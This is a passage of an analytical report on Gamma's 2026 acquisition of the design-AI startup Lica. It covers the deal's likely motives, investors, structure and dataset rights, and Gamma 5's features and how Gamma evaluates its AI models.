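On August 25, 2026, four months after Lica published its benchmark, TechCrunch reported that Gamma had acquired the startup and put Kalyanaraman and Mehta in charge of a new design research lab. The lab plans to explore multimodal communication and presentation styles suited to different audiences, according to *Rethinking Team Building*, a page about Gamma by the conference organiser AI Engineer.

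Gamma had been considering acquisitions for at least nine months. Ten days after the Series B announcement, Axios (2025) reported that Lee was "open to acquisitions". The phrase could also mean that Gamma was willing to be bought, but the company had just raised $68 million, so Lee was more likely talking about buying other companies.

### What Lica wanted

Lica wanted a way to get its work to a large number of people, and Gamma claimed more than 100 million users. More exactly, according to AI Engineer, over 100 million people had made something with Gamma since its launch, and together they had made more than 625 million items.

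Compared with the November 2025 figures, Gamma had gained about 30 million people and 225 million items in roughly nine months. That is about 800,000 items a day, fewer than the million a day Gamma reported in November. The difference may not mean that people were using Gamma less, because all these figures are rounded minimums and schools and offices are quieter in summer.

Even so, Gamma was gaining about 100,000 people a day, enough to measure improvements that a small startup could never detect. Suppose the lab wants to know whether better first drafts raise the share of newcomers who subscribe from 1.0% to 1.1%. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each of two groups, one with the old drafts and one with the new:

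people per group = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the starting share and d is the difference to detect. Each group needs 16 × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.001², or about 158,000 people, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Gamma could fill both groups in just over three days, while a startup with 1,000 newcomers a day would need more than ten months.

By comparison, Lica's May study of professional taste relied on ten designers. A lab would want both kinds of evidence, because subscription figures show only that one version sold better, while designers can point out that a headline is too tight or a colour is wrong.

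### What Gamma wanted

Gamma wanted formats beyond the slide deck. Mehta described output that adapts to the audience and to the communicator's goal. For example, the museum might report its spring attendance to its trustees, who set the budget, and to local residents, who might visit. The trustees may need a two-page document with monthly figures, and the residents a 15-second animated post. Both use the same facts, but a tool that only restyles slides can't turn one into the other.

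Lica's dataset and its first product, the video editor, covered several of the formats involved. The dataset also records what each design was for, but not whether the audience understood it or acted on it. Gamma is in a better position to find out, because people open shared presentations on its website, where it could measure how far they read. Combining the two kinds of data would be a good reason for the deal, though this is an inference. It would also be difficult, because when Lica's researchers trained a system on their own benchmark's measures, the scores rose but the designs became no better at conveying their purpose.

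Lica also has a more immediate technical fit with Gamma. AI Engineer describes a "conversion layer" in Gamma's software that turns HTML written by a language model into structured content for Gamma's editor. This layer has to identify each part of the page. If a model writes a timeline as a row of coloured boxes, the converter can keep the boxes, which look right but are tedious to edit, or recognise them as a timeline to which the user can add a date.

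Lica's layered files could help test such a converter. An engineer could turn one of the files into HTML, run the HTML through the converter, and compare the result with the original file to see which groups or text styles were lost.

If the lab trains its own image models, Gamma may also be able to add them fairly easily, because Gamma's image software connects to different models in a standard way and handles jobs such as cost tracking separately.

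### Investors on both sides

Accel and South Park Commons had backed both companies. Accel had invested in every Gamma round from the seed to the Series B and, according to Startup Intros, led Lica's seed round. South Park Commons had known Kalyanaraman since before Lica was founded.

Shared investors can introduce founders and vouch for them, so it is reasonable to suspect they helped. Having investors in common is much weaker evidence that Accel arranged the sale to rescue a struggling company. Gamma and Lica were both in San Francisco and worked on the same problem, so their founders could easily have met without an introduction.

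A shared investor also has less reason to argue about the price. Suppose Accel owned 15% of Gamma and 20% of Lica (the real stakes are not public). If Gamma paid an extra $1 million in cash, Accel would receive up to $200,000 from its Lica stake and lose about $150,000 through its Gamma stake. Its net gain would be at most about $50,000, and it would gain nothing if the two stakes were equal.

Investors with a stake in only one of the companies would care more about the price. Andreessen Horowitz, which led Gamma's last round and is not among Lica's known backers, would have wanted a lower price, while Village Global and Amjad Masad, who backed Lica early, would have wanted a higher one.

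### Price and structure

The companies did not disclose the deal's price or structure. Gamma could easily have afforded a modest price. At its 2025 valuation of $2.1 billion, $4 million, the reported size of Lica's seed round, would have equaled 0.19% of its shares.

The price would help show whether the sale was a success for Lica's founders. Startup investors usually hold preferred shares, which let them recover their investment before the founders receive anything. If investors had put in $4 million on those terms and Gamma paid $5 million, only $1 million might be left for the founders and staff. A buyer can also reward the founders separately, through salaries or shares they earn by staying, which the purchase price wouldn't include.

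The structure affects what Gamma can do with the dataset. Lica gave two different accounts of where its designs came from, and one of them involves an unnamed commercial design platform. If Lica had an agreement with such a platform, Gamma's rights could depend on the form of the deal:

| Form of deal | What Gamma receives | Effect on an agreement with a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of Lica's shares | The whole company, including its contracts and debts | Usually continues, unless it lets the platform cancel after a change of owner |
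| Purchase of selected assets | Only the items listed, such as code and data | The platform may have to approve the transfer |
| Hiring the founders and licensing the technology | The founders' work and permission to use what Lica made | Stays with Lica, which can pass on only the rights it has |

The word "acquired" suggests one of the first two forms, but companies and reporters sometimes use it loosely for the third.

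### Product, dataset and benchmark

Gamma and Lica also didn't say what would happen to Lica's product, which Entrepreneur UK was promoting to brands as recently as March. Any remaining customers would want to know whether the service will continue and who now holds any data Lica collected on their advertisements.

The benchmark's future is also undisclosed, but testing can continue without Gamma's help. Lica released the software under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute it, including for profit. The benchmark's data page on Hugging Face lists the same licence. Gamma can't revoke those rights from people who already have a copy and follow the licence's terms.

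Gamma could still stop maintaining the benchmark or publish later versions under stricter terms. It might prefer to keep new tests private, since they could help it choose models better than its competitors do. A licence also can't grant rights that Lica never had, so it still matters where the designs came from.

Gamma has more control over the dataset, because more than 99.9% of the layouts were never public. Releasing more would help researchers and perhaps attract some to the lab, but it would also help Canva and other competitors. If Gamma treats the dataset as an advantage, it will probably keep the rest private.

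The deal may also change who wants to work with Lica's founders. On August 26, South Park Commons' profile still described Lica's work for research labs and didn't mention Gamma. An independent supplier can sell the same data and tests to every lab, but a lab with its own presentation product may be less willing to buy them from Gamma, or to share an unreleased model for testing.

### Lica's other researchers

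Besides Mehta, Lica's dataset and benchmark papers have six authors between them. The dataset paper lists Elad Hirsch, Shubham Yadav and Mohit Garg, and *Graphic-Design-Bench* adds Adrienne Deganutti, Haonan Zhu and Jaejung Seol. All six used Lica email addresses, and Mehta's Sessionize profile mentions "a team of researchers and engineers", so Lica's team included more people than its two founders.

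There is no public sign that Hirsch, Deganutti, Zhu or Seol joined Gamma. It is unclear whether Yadav or Garg did. Hirsch's personal website gives the job title "Founding Research Scientist" at Lica and doesn't mention Gamma, but it is undated and its latest news item is from September 2024.

Hirsch would be a significant loss if Gamma didn't hire him. He co-wrote both papers and was working on models for graphic design and video editing. His earlier research, including a doctorate at the Technion in Israel, was on describing medical scans and other images when few examples are available. Design AI has a similar shortage of layered files.

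An email address doesn't prove that someone was a full-time employee. Media Production Show's undated page *Adrienne Deganutti* describes Deganutti as a doctoral researcher at the University of Surrey, with BBC funding for work on automatic audio descriptions of films. Deganutti and Mehta published another paper together in September 2026, but they could have finished most of the work before the deal.

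### Other deals in design AI

Companies bought design and media startups for different reasons in 2025 and 2026, and some mainly wanted a product. Adobe agreed in June 2026 to buy Topaz Labs, which makes software for improving images and videos. It planned to add Topaz's upscaling and restoration tools to Firefly, Adobe's AI service (Dina, 2026, *Adobe to acquire Topaz Labs for AI enhancement*). Figma, which makes design software, bought Weavy and kept its tool, which combines several image and video models, as a product called Figma Weave.

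Mistral, a French AI developer, bought Pimento, a startup in the market that Lica had tried to enter. *Mistral buys Paris adtech startup Pimento in its third acquisition of 2026* (Dina, 2026) describes Pimento as using generative AI to make advertising material. The purchase suggests that AI for advertising can attract a buyer, so Gamma's decision to assign Lica's founders to research rather than to their product for brands is a little more significant.

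Figma's other purchase, of the team behind Bud, was primarily a way to hire people. Gamma's deal is similar in that its clearest result is the founders' new jobs, but unlike that team, Lica also had a large private dataset.

Unity, which makes software for building video games, had a stronger interest in content. In November 2026, it bought Synty Studios, which makes simple 3D characters, buildings and other game parts. Kerr (2026) reports in *Unity acquires low-poly asset creator Synty Studios to feed its generative AI* that the aim was to supply Unity's generative AI platform. Synty had made more than 70,000 such parts since 2014. Lica's collection is far larger, but Synty's has a clearer origin because the studio made it. A buyer that wants training data may reasonably prefer fewer items that it is certain it can use.

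Investors in Taste Labs bet that AI developers would buy design judgments from an outside supplier. Lica's study gives some support for that bet, because the standard automatic judges were much worse than individual designers at predicting the majority's choice. But if such judgments are for sale, Gamma could buy them without owning a research company.

OpenAI's purchase of NextSlide, disclosed on August 8, may have mattered most to Gamma. OpenAI supplies some of the models in Gamma's product, and would compete with Gamma directly if it built a strong slide maker into ChatGPT. A supplier can usually offer its own product more cheaply because it doesn't pay another company's markup on the model. This gives Gamma a reason to develop something it can't buy from OpenAI. The NextSlide purchase probably didn't cause the Lica deal, though, since 17 days is a short time to negotiate an acquisition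 from the beginning.

### Research that Gamma couldn't rent

Gamma may have bought Lica for research it could not get any other way. It can pay to use a leading language model from several companies, but few could offer 1.5 million layered designs with their text, groups and animations intact. Gamma also put Lica's founders in charge of a lab instead of a product, which suggests it was interested in their research.

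Other researchers valued Lica's work too. Zhu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both used the public sample in papers published after the deal. Neither team had access to the private dataset, so their papers provide little evidence of its value.

A weakness of this explanation is that Lica was already in the business of helping research labs, so Gamma could presumably have paid for a copy of the dataset or a set of private tests without buying the company. Buying it would add exclusive use and the founders' full attention.

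The research may also lose value quickly. Canva's researchers have worked with a collection nearly seven times as large as Lica's, and GPT-6 Astra became much better at building editable slides without any known help from Lica. Noronha favoured careful prompting over training models for particular tasks. A benchmark would suit that approach better than a training set, because it helps in choosing between models, but Lica's benchmark is public and Gamma could use it for free.

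### A hire of two founders

The alternative is that Gamma mainly wanted to hire Kalyanaraman and Mehta, whose product hadn't found a large market. Lica had changed direction several times, and the promotional article from March mentioned only one client, unnamed, and no revenue. South Park Commons listed no open jobs at Lica the day after the deal became public, though a newly acquired company might well stop hiring.

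Lica's finances may also have been a reason to sell. If eight people cost $200,000 each per year, a $4 million seed round would last 30 months, until about June 2027. By August 2026, Lica would have had around ten months of money left, and founders often start looking for new funding or a buyer around then. This rough guess leaves out the pre-seed money, any revenue and computing costs, and it assumes all six of Mehta's co-authors were employees.

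The founders' earlier work at Microsoft made them unusually well suited to Gamma, so they could have been worth hiring even if Gamma never used their dataset. If their co-authors did not join Gamma, that would also suggest that the deal was to hire the two founders.

Still, Gamma could have simply offered them jobs. Buying the company costs more, but it gives the investors some return and prevents later disputes over whether the founders are using technology that belongs to Lica. It also gives Gamma the dataset, if Lica had the right to sell it.

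The acquisition looks somewhat more like a hire, because the founders' move to Gamma is certain, while Gamma's rights to the dataset and its plans for the benchmark are not. But Gamma seems to have hired them for their research. It gave the founders, both experienced product builders, a lab instead of asking them to work on its main product, which was six weeks from a major relaunch.

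## Gamma's product and research since the deal

Gamma released Gamma 5 on October 6, 2026, six weeks after TechCrunch reported the acquisition. The release included a new editor, a more capable AI agent and a much larger library of styles.

Gamma 5's editor lets users move anything anywhere, which reverses one of the company's founding decisions. As recently as March, Sacra's *Gamma builds a new content format* described the lack of freeform placement as Gamma's core design choice. Users can still use ready-made "smart layouts" and switch between those and freeform placement, according to Gamma's homepage, *Best AI Presentation Maker & Website Builder*.

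With freeform placement, text can again become too small to read on a phone, a problem the cards had solved. If the museum's 1920-pixel slide shrinks to fit a phone screen 390 pixels wide, the headline's 80-pixel letters become 16 pixels high, and a 30-pixel caption becomes an unreadable 6. Gamma's launch note doesn't explain how freeform slides adapt to phones. But these slides should be easier to export to PowerPoint, which also stores fixed positions. Gamma's *Changelog* lists repeated fixes for exports in which text shifted, images failed to appear or charts were too tall for a slide.

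Gillin reports that the agent can now write code and arrange elements in a sandbox, an isolated workspace where it can also generate images, do web research and review its own output. Before it makes any slides, users can work with it on an outline, the intended audience and the visual approach.

Gamma's previous agent already did research and waited for the user to approve an outline, but it offered only four styles: minimal, visual, classic and consultant. Users of Gamma 5 can describe any look they want or supply an example. Google (2026) had announced a similar option in June, which lets people attach an existing presentation as a style reference for new ones in Google Slides.

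Gamma also runs automated checks for text that spills off a slide and for awkwardly cropped images. It hasn't published how they work, but detecting overflow is mostly arithmetic. The museum's headline starts at 900 and has a line height of 96. If it wraps onto a second line, it ends at 900 + 2 × 96 = 1092, 12 pixels below the bottom of the slide. A bad crop is harder to detect because the software must distinguish the parts of a photo that matter, such as a visitor's head, from parts that may be fine to cut, such as some of the sky.

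### "AI smell"

Noronha told Gillin that since early 2026 Gamma had heard more complaints about what he called "AI smell". The complaints were about repetitive layouts, generic pictures and predictable design choices. He said AI-made presentations "all have a distinctive tell" and that people wanted to use AI without making it obvious.

Competitors had noticed the complaint too. Pitch, which makes presentation software, promises first drafts that are "not like every other AI deck" on a page aimed at Gamma's users. Designers outside the presentation business have the same worry. May (2026), in *This rebrand of a voice-journalling app looks lovely*, describes a studio that used generative AI while trying to avoid its clichés. These examples show that the complaint is familiar, but they don't show how many people share it.

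Earlier versions of Gamma built every presentation from the same small set of components, which probably contributed to the sameness. The company has responded mainly by offering more variety. In March, Martechvibe's *Gamma Introduces Gamma Imagine* mentioned more than 100 newly designed templates. By October, Gamma had thousands, made by human designers and AI.

If ten speakers at a conference each chose one of 100 templates at random, there would be a 37% chance that at least two chose the same one. With 3,000 templates, the chance would be 1.5%. Users don't choose at random, so popular templates will still turn up often. Templates also can't remove signs of AI use in the wording or pictures. Gamma favours illustrations over AI-generated photos, which avoids distorted hands and inconsistent lighting, but a common illustration style could become just as recognisable.

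### How Gamma chooses its models

Gamma hasn't published the internal evaluations it uses to choose among its more than 20 models. Its best-documented experiment on users dates from around 2024, when it had 16 employees and 17 million users. Anthropic's *Gamma helps teams create polished presentations with Claude* describes an A/B test in which one group of users got Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, and another got the model Gamma was already using.

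Before the test, only about half of the feedback on harder jobs, such as turning a long document into a presentation, was positive. Noronha called that "an F". Anthropic reports that positive feedback rose by 30% with Claude, which could mean from 50% to either 65% or 80%. The share of free users who became subscribers rose by 20% (from 1% to 1.2%, for example).

The result is weak evidence about design. Noronha said users particularly liked Claude's tone, because presentations written by the previous model had all sounded the same and "very salesy". At that time Gamma's fixed components determined much of the layout, so better writing may have produced most of the gain. Anthropic was also advertising its model and gave no sample sizes.

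Of the three signals that Gamma now tracks in its experiments (editing, sharing and payment), editing is the hardest to interpret. A user may edit a slide because it is poor or because it is good enough to be worth refining. Here are invented results for two models that each made 1,000 presentations:

| What the user did | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned it without editing | 500 | 250 |
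| Edited it, then abandoned it | 200 | 50 |
| Edited it, then shared it | 200 | 450 |
| Shared it without editing | 100 | 250 |

Users edited 400 of Model A's presentations and 500 of Model B's. If Gamma counted every edit as a failure, it would choose Model A, even though users shared more than twice as many of Model B's presentations (700 against 300). The type of edit also matters. A user who drags a headline back onto the slide is fixing the model's mistake, but one who replaces last month's figures may be happy with the design.

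A user who shares a presentation found it good enough to send, but it may still be poorly designed. A teacher with a class in ten minutes may share an ugly one. A well-designed presentation may also go unshared because a manager's meeting was cancelled.

Judging models by whether users pay can even favor a worse model, because asking the agent for changes uses up a free user's credits. If a free allowance covers 12 requests, a good model that needs two requests per presentation gives the user six presentations before they have to pay, while a worse model that needs four gives them only three. Some people will give up, but others may subscribe sooner. Gamma would have to track how long subscribers stay to tell whether a rise in subscriptions came from a better model.

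None of the three signals detects sameness well. Each user in an experiment judges one presentation, while a person who notices a tell has seen dozens. If a style wins the test, Gamma has a reason to give it to everyone, and it may then become the next tell. A better test would ask people who watch many presentations, or measure how similar each new design is to others made that week.

Gamma collects some information about audiences, since its API can return data on how people engage with a shared presentation. In *Lead Data Scientist*, a job advertisement, Gamma says the questions for its first data scientist would include "what makes a good AI-generated presentation". It also advertised for its first user researcher, who would find out how people really use AI to create. Gamma had more than 70 million users by then, so it had long relied on usage figures without a specialist in either job.

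### Noronha's claim and the April scores

Noronha said the models that arrange elements in Gamma 5 "do a really good job now." In Lica's April tests, the best model's placements of a missing component overlapped the original positions by only 0.24 on average.

Newer models explain part of the difference. On the task of rebuilding scientific diagrams as editable slides, GPT-6 Astra scored about seven times as high as GPT-5.5 at the same effort. People who make slides for a living have noticed a change too. In *The slide who loved me*, Warnock (2026) interviewed Tobias Haefele, the chief executive of Riplo, which uses its own software to do consulting for private equity firms. Haefele's team had made a dense 50-slide analysis in three days. He estimated that similar work would have taken two to four weeks a year earlier, and even five months earlier it had seemed impossible. But Haefele is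 selling a service, and clients buy such slides mainly for their analysis.

Gamma's models also have an easier task in some respects. Lica's test accepted only one position for each component, while the agent in Gamma 5 arranges its own slide and can choose from many good positions. The agent doesn't have to identify a font from a picture either, because it chose the font.

Lee and colleagues wrote in October that existing methods for composing designs gave limited support for revising a layout after seeing it rendered. A product that renders, checks and repairs each slide can make a moderately reliable model look much better. If one slide in ten has a visible fault, 35% of ten-slide presentations will be free of faults (0.9¹⁰). If the product finds and fixes nine out of ten faults, that rises to 90% (0.99¹⁰).

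Noronha was promoting a new product, and Gillin's article gives no test results for it. Gamma was also under pressure to impress because Google and Anthropic, like OpenAI, were suppliers that competed with it. Google was adding slide generation to its own software, and Anthropic had launched Claude Design in April.

Better models and the checks could make Noronha's statement broadly true without contradicting Lica's results. But nobody appears to have run Lica's tests on Gamma 5 or asked professional designers to rate its slides, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

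A slide can also be well arranged and still not be what the user wanted. In *Please give new users access to the Classic Generation Experience*, Hege Linneberg complained about the agent that preceded Gamma 5. Linneberg's clients prepare their text carefully and want Gamma to turn it into slides, not to "reinterpret or rebuild" it. They found the older generator simpler and more predictable. This is one customer's experience, but it suggests a drawback of giving the agent more freedom. Gamma 5 lets users fix a slide by hand afterwards, but this is different from controlling how the agent divides up their text.

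### The lab's first three months

No known source credits the lab or Lica with any part of Gamma 5. Gamma doesn't mention either in its launch note or on its homepage, and Noronha attributed much of the rebuild to better AI models. Six weeks would also have been very little time for a new lab to change a product of this size. Kalyanaraman and Mehta could have started before the deal became public, but there is no evidence that they did.

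As of early December 2026, the lab had no known papers, models, datasets or published results. Mehta and Deganutti's September paper on using benchmark scores as a training signal came out after the deal, but nothing identifies it as the lab's work. It is unclear whether Gamma has changed Lica's website or public code. Hirsch and colleagues invited other researchers to collaborate on the dataset in March, and Gamma hasn't said whether that offer still stands.

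The lack of public results is weak evidence that the lab has achieved nothing, because a little over three months is short for a research project and Gamma may prefer to keep useful results from its competitors.

Job advertisements give a better idea of what Gamma wants from its research. In *Research Engineer* (2026), the company sought someone to build "models for visual communication", which it called "a foundational bet for the company". The engineer would fine-tune models that process both pictures and text, teach them to create and criticise layouts, design benchmarks and collect training data. The salary was $180,000 to $340,000, plus shares. The advertisement names neither Lica nor the lab. None of the 25 newest openings on a16z's *Careers at Gamma.app* in early September was for a design research lab, but that list also left out the research engineer job, which was open at the time.

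This is a clear change from 2024, when Noronha told Anthropic that Gamma had not needed to train or even fine-tune its own models because good outside ones were available. The change may have begun before the deal. Gamma first listed the job on April 17, and a week later it advertised another *Research Engineer* job, which focused more on prompts and evaluations but also included some fine-tuning.

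However, Gamma may have rewritten the first advertisement since April. In the version online in September, Gamma mentions more than 100 million users. At its average growth rate between November and August, it would have had only about 86 million in mid-April.

The date of the wording matters because Gamma also wrote that the field had little training data and few evaluations. If Gamma wrote that in April, it was describing a shortage that Lica could help fill. If Gamma wrote it after the acquisition, it either still wanted more data than Lica's 1.5 million designs could provide or didn't have full use of them.
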